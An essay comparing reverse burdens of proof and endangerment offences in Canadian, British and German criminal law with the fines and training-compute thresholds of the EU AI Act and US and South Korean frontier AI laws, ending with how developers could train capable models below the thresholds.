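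Canada's Supreme Court set out a more structured test in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash. Once the prosecution proved possession, he had to prove that he was not a dealer, and dealing could bring life imprisonment. The court held that such a rule violates the presumption of innocence, because a judge may have to convict despite a reasonable doubt. The government can still justify the rule if its aim is important enough and the rule is rationally connected to that aim, limits the right as little as possible and has proportionate effects. The presumption against Oakes failed the rational connection requirement because possessing a very small amount of a drug does not suggest dealing.

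Two years later, in *R v Whyte*, the same court upheld a presumption that a drunk person in the driver's seat had control of the car, unless he proved that he had not got in to set it in motion. The court called the presumption a "restrained parliamentary response to a pressing social problem" (quoted in Glover, 2006, *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*).

### A driver asleep in his van

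On the evening of 9 February 2001, police in Essex found Peter Sheldrake asleep in his locked van in a public car park. According to the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, an expert calculated that he would have been over the alcohol limit until about 11.40 the next morning. The Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence for someone to be in charge of a vehicle in a public place while over the limit, unless they prove there was "no likelihood" of their driving while still over it. The magistrates decided that Sheldrake had not proved this.

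| Fact | Who must prove it | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| He was in charge of a vehicle in a public place | The prosecution | Raise a reasonable doubt |
| A test showed that he was over the limit | The prosecution | Challenge the test |
| His level at the time of the offence was at least as high as in the test | Nobody; the court assumes it | Prove that he drank after the offence and that this put him over the limit |
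| Someone over the limit is a danger at the wheel | Nobody; Parliament has settled it | Nothing |
| He was likely to drive while still over the limit | Nobody; the court convicts unless he disproves it | Prove, on the balance of probabilities, that there was no likelihood |

The assumption about the test comes from another statute, which a judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, reproduces.

Sheldrake won in the High Court by two judges to one, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The majority reasoned that the real evil was the likelihood of drunk driving. If Sheldrake had to disprove that likelihood, magistrates could convict him while doubting that it existed. The majority therefore required him only to produce some evidence against it.

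The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously restored the defendant's full burden of proof in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). Lord Bingham called the High Court's view of the offence "too simple and only partly correct". Since 1872, it had been an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine, whether or not the person was likely to move it.

Parliament added the defence only in 1956, after complaints about injustice. One peer told of a man who had left his car unlit outside his house and got drunk after dinner. Police asked him to turn on the lights, then prosecuted him for being drunk in charge of the car when he came out in his pyjamas to do so. Lord Bingham thought the burden of proof relatively restrained, since Parliament could have kept the offence without any defence.

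He also found that, even if the burden did infringe the presumption of innocence, it was proportionate to the deaths and injuries that unfit drivers cause. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* gives another reason for the decision, which is that the driver knows his own plans far better than the prosecution does. Lord Carswell added that a drinker can make it impossible for himself to drive. Giving a friend the keys would probably be one way.

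If it were enough that Parliament could have left out the defence, almost any reversed burden would be justified. The Lords did not treat it as enough. The same judgment dealt with a man charged with belonging to Hamas, a banned organisation. The statute gave him a defence if he proved that the group was not banned when he joined and that he had taken no part in it since. By three to two, the Lords held that he only had to produce some evidence of this. The offence was so broad that it could catch people who had done nothing blameworthy, and it carried up to ten years in prison, compared with three months for Sheldrake's.

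*The Burden of Proof Unresolved*, a 2005 note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, called the Lords' answers in the ruling "rather unsatisfactory". The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth sympathised with the person who has a few drinks and sensibly decides to sleep in the back of the car. Glover replies that driving is a dangerous, licensed activity, and that a driver who chooses it can be taken to have accepted the burden of proof along with the licence. That argument applies better to a factory owner than to Sheldrake, whose best option after drinking may have been to stay where he was.

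### British workplaces: the reverse of the American arrangement

When OSHA enforces a standard, it has to prove the breach but not the danger. By contrast, prosecutors must prove a risk under the general duties of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. These duties require employers to protect workers and the public from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Once the prosecution has proved the risk, section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

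In January 2003 Shaun Riley, an employee of the company Chargot, died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him under its load. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, investigators found that he had not been wearing a seat belt and that there had been no training, helmets or risk assessments. In 2008 the House of Lords unanimously rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to prove which of these failures broke the law. The Act requires employers to achieve a result, explains 9SJS, a Manchester barristers' chambers, so proof that they did not achieve it is enough to shift the burden of proof to them. A director of Chargot's group had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs.

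The risk must be material, not trivial or fanciful. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction over a small boy who had jumped from some playground steps and later died. Children face the risk of ordinary steps every day.

An injury at work is usually good evidence of a material risk. Without an injury, the prosecution has to prove the risk from other facts, which can include breaches of technical rules. In a later case, published by the National Archives, about a death involving automatic gates, the prosecution relied on the death and also alleged breaches of British and European standards. An unguarded press behind a locked door would be hard to prosecute under the general duties, because nobody could show a material risk. A separate regulation on guarding might still apply.

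Section 17 of the Act covers approved codes of practice, which give practical advice on meeting a legal requirement. Not following a code is not an offence. But if the accused did not follow a relevant part of it, a criminal court must treat the matter as proved against him unless he satisfies the court that he met the requirement in another way. Suppose a regulation requires effective protection from the jaws of a press and the approved code recommends a fixed guard. An owner who instead uses a light beam that stops the press when a hand breaks it can defend himself by proving that the beam works, but not by pointing out that nobody has been hurt yet.

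The approach allows better methods without making the prosecution prove from scratch what counts as good protection. It also avoids one weakness of American variances, that employers must obtain them in advance. The owner takes a risk, however, because he learns whether the court accepts his method only after installing it.

The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), reasoning that employers "have chosen to engage in work or commercial activity (probably for gain)" and control the risks they create. Breaches of the general duties then led only to fines, but since January 2009 they have carried up to two years in prison. This makes the reversed burden harder to justify, especially when the defendant is an individual manager.

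### German law: endangering someone in particular

German lawyers distinguish offences of abstract endangerment from offences of concrete endangerment, and the criminal code's drink-driving sections include one of each. Under section 316, driving while unfit through alcohol is an offence even on an empty road, punishable by up to one year in prison. Under section 315c, the maximum is five years if the driver endangers another person's life or health, or valuable property. The prosecution must then show something like a near miss, in which only chance prevented an accident.

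The courts treat any driver at 0.11 percent blood alcohol or above as unfit, whatever the other evidence. From about 0.03 percent, they may find a driver unfit if he also made mistakes typical of drunkenness. A separate traffic law makes driving at 0.05 percent a regulatory offence, normally with a fine and a short driving ban but no criminal conviction. The penalty rises as proof of danger becomes stronger, which fits punishment to evidence better than a single offence with a single threshold.

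Some offences of abstract endangerment have an exception for conduct that clearly posed no danger. Under section 326, illegal waste disposal is not punishable if the amount is so small that it obviously could not have harmed people or the environment. For arson in a home, Germany's highest criminal court has left open whether it would make an exception for an arsonist who had made absolutely sure that nobody was inside, and it has done so only for buildings small enough to check at a glance.

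### The careful driver who breaks the limit

A driver whose tests show that she drives safely slightly above the alcohol limit might drive home carefully at that level. Douglas Husak, an American legal philosopher, thinks the state needs a very good reason to punish her. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe several conditions he sets in his book *Overcriminalization*. The conduct must be wrongful, and the offence must concern a harm or evil that is not trivial and be no broader than necessary. More than half of the people who commit the offence must cause harm or create an unjustified risk.

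That last condition resembles the *Leary* test, except that it applies to the definition of a crime instead of a presumption. A criminal offence of running an unguarded press would narrowly fail the condition in the earlier example, where 47 percent of such presses were dangerous. Washington's cannabis limit for drivers might fail too, since THC in the blood is a poor sign of impairment.

Husak accepts that the law cannot always exempt people who know their conduct is safe, but he calls this "unfortunate" and thinks it should be "tolerated reluctantly".

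The philosophers of criminal law Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall agree with part of this. The careful driver neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk, and they think the phrase "abstract endangerment" obscures this by suggesting that she endangers people in some special way. If the only reason for punishing her were that her driving was dangerous, the court would have to let her prove that it was safe.

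One justification for punishing a driver who was over the alcohol limit but endangered no one has two steps. First, the state may regulate an activity if this prevents harm efficiently and does not burden people unreasonably. Advice about drinking would not be enough, because drivers overrate their own skill, and an exception for drivers who know they are safe would attract those who are wrong about it. The state therefore needs a fixed limit. Second, citizens ought to obey a legitimate limit, so the disobedience itself wrongs the public even if nobody was in danger.

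One objection is that the state could exempt drivers who pass a test, as environmental regulators exempt factories that prove their waste is harmless. Duff and Marshall reply that such a scheme would cost money, and that if drivers paid for it, the rich could buy exemption from rules that bind everyone else. The scheme would also leave the problem in place, because a safe driver who skipped the test would still be breaking a rule without endangering anyone.

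The argument may also prove too much, because it applies to every legitimate regulation, including rules on carrying documents. Duff and Marshall accept this but answer that the wrong is only a reason to make the breach a crime, and other considerations can outweigh it. An administrative fine may be the better response.

Both sides assume that the state may criminalise conduct only if it is wrongful. Cornford (2017), in *Rethinking the Wrongness Constraint on Criminalisation*, questions this premise. He agrees that punishing harmless and blameless conduct is normally impermissible, but denies that this is a strict rule.

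Duff and Marshall have the stronger argument that the careful driver should face some penalty, because a limit would not work if each driver could reinterpret it. But their argument does not show that she deserves the same penalty as a driver who endangered others. It also depends on the limit being well chosen, and drivers have less reason to respect a cannabis limit that does not track impairment. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template, adds a safeguard by requiring courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm that the offence is meant to prevent.

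### Fines under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can impose administrative fines without a criminal trial. For companies other than small ones, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Must the authority show harm or danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% | Only for some bans |
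| Most duties for high-risk systems, including CE marking and registration | €15 million or 3% | No |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | No, but the Commission must find intent or negligence |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | No |

The banned practices include both kinds of offence that German lawyers distinguish, or close equivalents. An AI system that manipulates people is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A system that reads employees' emotions at work is banned without proof of either, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose.

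Harm still affects the size of a fine, because national authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. But a company with a turnover of €10 billion faces the same €300 million maximum for leaving the CE mark off a harmless recruitment system as for selling one so inaccurate that it rejects qualified applicants, so any difference between the two fines depends on the authority's judgement.

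Calling a fine administrative does not remove the protections of criminal law. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal because of its purpose and severity. It still allowed a regulator to impose the fine because a court could fully review the decision. Large fines under the AI Act will probably be treated the same way. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a Commission fine on the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

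EU competition law shows how much an authority can presume when it imposes a penalty. If a parent company wholly owns a subsidiary, the Commission presumes that the parent controls the subsidiary's conduct, and can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice accepted this presumption even though it is difficult to rebut. The Court required only that a presumption be proportionate to its aim, that the company be able to bring evidence against it, and that the company's rights of defence be protected.

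An AI provider has weaker grounds than Salabiaku or Sheldrake to complain about a presumption of fault. It chose a regulated business, it knows how it built its system, and it has lawyers. Once the authority has proved that the provider skipped a required risk assessment, it seems fair to ask the provider to show that it took proper care. If the provider has no record of a safety test that it had to document, the authority can reasonably conclude that the provider did not run the test.

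A company should still be able to dispute that it was at fault, however. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice held that a regulator must show that a breach was intentional or negligent. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. This standard is lenient for the regulator, but a company whose records a supplier secretly falsified might still escape a fine.

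Danger should be harder to presume, because an authority that increases a fine on the ground that a model put people at risk is punishing the provider for the risk as well as for the breach. The authority should have to prove that risk. This should rarely be an unreasonable burden, since the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. If the provider blocks the evaluation, the Commission can fine it for that instead of guessing what the evaluation would have found.

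A provider might also argue that its general-purpose model was never capable enough to fall under the duties it neglected. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than a set amount of compute. A fine that depends on this presumption is fair if the provider had a real chance to contest the presumption beforehand and did not, much as Sheldrake could have avoided conviction by making sure he could not drive. The fine would be much less fair if the Commission had refused to consider good evidence about the model, or if the threshold was badly chosen.

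## Drafting a compute threshold

The drafter of a compute threshold has to decide what counts as training compute, what crossing the threshold proves, who may dispute that, which duties apply during a dispute and who may change the number. These decisions determine how much chance a provider has to contest the threshold.

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a language model and sell access to it in Europe, the United States and South Korea. It will use 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and expects them to run at 40 percent of that speed on average. Together they will perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a training run of 87 days will use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company can check this figure against the model's design. Training usually takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token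 (a fragment of text), so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens also takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts as training compute

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act covers more than the main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a provider must count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, experiments that only informed its staff, and the training of auxiliary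 models, such as those that score answers.

The provider can also leave out of its count the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs are used to train the new one, a technique called distillation. Suppose the provider already owns a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses 10^24 FLOP to generate training data with that model and 8 × 10^24 to train a smaller model on the data. The total is 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the smaller model may have acquired much of the larger one's ability.

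The first version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, addressed this gap by also covering distilled models that had cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. The amended Act's definition refers only to the amount of compute used in training.

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent. This margin makes no difference for an estimate of 3 × 10^25, because the true figure would still be at least 2.1 × 10^25. But a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 might really have used 1.04 × 10^25 and unknowingly crossed the 10^25 threshold. That mistake should not lead to a fine, because the Commission must find intent or negligence to impose one.

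A drafter also has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever its name, and adds up their compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider later uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it. This reading also delays some duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a version released today may qualify for the later deadline if it comes from an older run.

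Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model once it uses more than a third of the original compute to do so, which is 10^25 FLOP for the model in our example. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In this example, a developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cut the threshold for customers who modify its model to a third of what it would otherwise be.

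California's shorter rule counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The rule does not mention synthetic data, so a developer and the state could disagree about whether a model that relied heavily on it meets the threshold.

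### What crossing the line proves

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies any model with such capabilities as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger. Providers of these models must meet extra safety duties, which the July 2026 amendments did not delay, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

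The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of such models have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. The figure is only indicative and appears in the guidelines, not in the Act. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may still qualify.

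The Commission raised this figure after a public consultation. It decided that the smaller models among its original examples, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover. As with the power presses, the result depends on choosing the right population.

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower figure reflected the worry that a small specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rule.

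California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the threshold is part of the definition, a developer cannot avoid the classification by showing that its model is mediocre, just as a driver in *Burg* could not avoid the blood alcohol limit by showing that he was sober. The developer can dispute only the operation count or whether the model is general enough to qualify.

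This is easier to defend in California than it would be in Europe, because the threshold is ten times higher and the duties are lighter. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the duties as published safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection. The fuller duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, smaller frontier developers must publish a less demanding report. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it indicates which companies can afford the paperwork.

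A fixed definition also misses dangerous models below the threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it leaves that problem to future legislation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. The original version defined a "large developer" partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The compute threshold remains 10^26, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A federal executive order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider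 too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, but the order does not itself repeal any state law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26. According to the science ministry, to qualify, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a wide scale. Developers of systems that meet all the criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

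The Korean scheme uses compute as a filter to exclude most models with little effort, and its other criteria then exclude large models that pose little risk. Developers face uncertainty, however, because they can calculate their compute in advance but cannot be sure how officials will apply the other criteria.

### Contesting the EU's presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

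Under the guidelines, the company can show either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but they create no systemic risk. The first is enough because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. The European Commission repeats the point in its published answers to questions. Read literally, the provision seems to allow only the second argument, so the company would have to concede that its model is among the most capable.

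The argument about capability is more promising. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advise providers to add anything else relevant to capability, such as the model's size, training data, training methods and expected use of tools. Suppose the best models solve 80 percent of a set of hard programming and science problems, and the company forecasts from smaller trial models that its new one will solve 50 percent. That would be good evidence, especially if other benchmarks showed a similar gap. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider needs a better case for a model at 3 × 10^25 than for one at 1.1 × 10^25.

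Because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, the presumption becomes easier to rebut as the best models improve. This does not settle whether 10^25 is still the right threshold.

The argument about risk is much narrower, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to lift the classification. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still poses the risk that the refusals are meant to control. The Commission's position is sensible, since users may find ways around refusals, and a provider freed from its duties would no longer have to check whether the refusals work.

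The guidelines are less clear about a model that never learned the dangerous material because its developer removed it from the training data. They list data curation among the facts that bear on capability, which suggests that the removal could help the company, but the Commission might call it a safety measure. The better reading is that the Commission should ask what the model can do, including after someone has tried to teach it the missing material, rather than why it lacks an ability.

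#### How strong the evidence must be

The Act and the guidelines describe the company's burden differently. Article 52 refers to arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds like a burden of persuasion. The guidelines put on it a burden of "adducing evidence", which sounds like the lighter burden of production. They add that the Commission will ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Evenly balanced evidence calls the presumption into question, but perhaps not manifestly, so the company would probably lose. A drafter could avoid this doubt by stating which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

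The EU used almost the same words in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which presumes that online platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with extra duties but lets them present substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, they are not. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It rejected those of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the EU's General Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge in July 2024.

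There is no public record of the same thing happening under the AI Act. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the list or any decision on a rebuttal. Providers submit notifications through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has attempted a rebuttal. If the Commission published even a short summary of each decision, later applicants could see what evidence works.

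The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models that meet the test. Relevant factors include evaluation results, the number of users and access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. California has no equivalent power over a dangerous model below its threshold.

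### Rebuttal through a trusted third party

In the EU procedure, the company supplies the evidence about its own model. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department chose a different source of evidence when it added a presumption about computer chips to its export rules.

A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know what they are for. The department acted after reports that chips TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made for another customer had ended up in processors sold by Huawei, which is under American export restrictions. The rule presumes that any logic chip made with advanced technology (the 16/14-nanometre node or below) is a powerful data-centre chip, so exporting it to many countries requires a licence.

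The factory can rebut the presumption if a chip designer that the department has approved or authorised vouches for the chip. It can also do so if an approved packaging company, which puts the finished silicon into its casing, confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a concern, generally fewer than 30 billion. The factory may make the same count itself if it packages the chip outside China and certain other countries. In most cases the factory doesn't have to rely on an unknown customer's word, and the companies that vouch for chips risk losing a valuable status if they lie.

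Independent evaluators could play this role for AI models. A provider would rebut the presumption with a report from an approved laboratory instead of its own benchmark results. This would require enough competent laboratories, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines described external evaluation as a developing field with potentially inconsistent methods. The evaluators would also need access to the model itself, whereas a packaging company can just count transistors.

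### Duties during a dispute

Suppose the company settles its plans on 1 March 2027. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large training run, so the company must notify it by 15 March. Training starts on 1 April and passes 10^25 FLOP on 30 April, about a third of the way through. On the Commission's reading, the company's extra duties begin then, even if the Commission has not yet replied to the company's arguments. If the Commission accepts them on 1 August, the duties end that day but were valid until then. If it rejects them, the duties continue.

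This arrangement discourages weak arguments, because they do not delay the company's duties. It also protects the public if the model proves more capable than the company forecast. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a company with a good case could spend months meeting duties that should not apply to it. The Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper after it receives complete information. A similar deadline would suit the AI Act, perhaps with an extension for cases that need testing.

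Early notification also requires the company to present its arguments before the model exists, when its evidence is weakest. The Commission has softened this by saying it may consider information submitted later. It may also accept the arguments conditionally, and the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Providers have a right to request reassessment after six months for models that the Commission has designated, but not for models classified through the compute threshold. The Commission could still reconsider a model classified this way if it is no longer among the most advanced, but the Act gives its provider no clear procedure for asking.

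If the company never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before fining proceedings begin. The Commission can take these measures only if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, so a late notification would not be enough by itself.

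The European Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It took its first formal step on 29 August 2026, when it sent model providers binding requests for information, as reported in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, not the classification of any model.

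### Who may change the number

A legislature can keep the power to change a compute threshold or give it to another body. The AI Act says the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. In May 2026 the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

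In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, so quick changes are unlikely. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend updates. New York's figure is also in the statute, although the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). South Korea's government can change its figure by decree.

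Delegating the power to update a threshold makes most sense when the threshold rests on technical evidence that changes quickly, as a compute threshold does. The drafter should then state what the threshold is meant to track, so that a court can tell whether an update stays within the delegated power. The AI Act does this by tying its threshold to the capabilities of the most advanced models. California's definition states no such purpose, but this matters less because the legislature can change the definition for any reason.

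### One model under each rule

The company's model falls on different sides of the line depending on where it is sold.

| Rule and status in early December 2026 | Line | Effect of crossing it | How a developer can contest the effect | The model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (in force) | More than 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities | Show that the model lacks them or presents no systemic risk | Covered unless the company rebuts the presumption |
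| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (in use, not binding) | More than 10^23, and generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that the model is general-purpose | Show that the model can do only a narrow range of tasks | Covered |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 | The model meets the definition of a frontier model | Dispute the compute figure or the model's generality | Not covered |
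| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force) | At least 10^26, plus criteria on technology and risk | Safety duties if the system meets every criterion | Dispute any of the criteria | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Duty to report to the government | Dispute the compute figure or type of data | Would not have been covered |
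| US chip rule (took effect January 2025) | Logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below | Rebuttable presumption that it is an advanced data-centre chip | Obtain confirmation from an approved company, or count transistors when packaging it | The rule applies to the chips, not the model |

The company's home state therefore imposes no requirements on this model under SB 53, while the EU requires a full risk assessment. The House's FRONTIER Act, which sets its threshold at 10^26, would not cover the model either.

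If the company later uses another 8 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California and, from January 2027, in New York. If the company's revenue is $200 million, it has only the lighter duties in both states. South Korean officials would have to consider whether the technology and the risks meet their other criteria. In Europe, if the Commission had accepted the company's arguments about the original model, the company would have to notify the Commission again, because the decision relied on benchmark forecasts for a model trained with about a quarter of the compute.

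## Keeping a compute threshold accurate

The EU's AI Act covers the Californian company's model on the presumption that training compute indicates capability and capability indicates danger. The threshold picks out the right models only if both links hold. A blood alcohol limit relies on a stable relationship, since 0.08 percent impairs a driver today much as it did in 1983. The relationship between compute and capability changes because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

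### From compute to capability to risk

Two papers from 2024 opened the debate. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not for deciding what their developers must then do. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable for regulators to rely on, and that nobody had given a clear scientific reason for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

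Heim later helped to write a detailed defence of thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Much of its case is practical. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford the duties.

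A comparison of 231 language models found that those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text. Compute is a weaker guide to the abilities that worry legislators. It only weakly predicts a model's average score over many tasks, and it doesn't reliably predict the score on any one task, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

Erben and colleagues also warn that the link has weakened. Developers used to get most of their gains from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They now get more from later training and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues admit they would probably not have foreseen this shift a year earlier. In another case, a small model's score on a school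 mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks AI development, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. Over much of that period the largest publicly known training run hardly grew. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 it still listed xAI's next model, Grok 4, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26. Developers may well have trained larger models without publishing the figures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

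The relationship between capability and risk is harder to measure, and Erben and colleagues call it poorly understood. Risk depends partly on who can use the model and partly on society's defences. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is more dangerous before defenders have used similar models to repair those flaws.

Some of Hooker's objections are weaker than they were in 2024. She complained that the policies did not explain how to count compute for newer techniques, and the Commission's guidelines now explain this in some detail. She also warned that small models could outperform large ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But she expected fixed numbers to go out of date quickly, and the EU and California have not changed their thresholds.

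### Capable models below the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer can save without losing capability. The last column of the table applies these estimates to a model as capable as one trained from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute | Training compute needed |
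|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | The new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times | As little as 3 × 10^24 |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76 percent | 7.2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| More computation at the time of use | The model makes many attempts or reasons for longer, using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount | About 100 times | About 3 × 10^23 |
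| The same, for mathematics and coding | The model uses 100,000 to 1 million times the most efficient amount | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 |

Distillation or heavy computation at the time of use could put the model below the EU's threshold. Model expansion would do so only if it saved more than about two-thirds of the compute. These estimates are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

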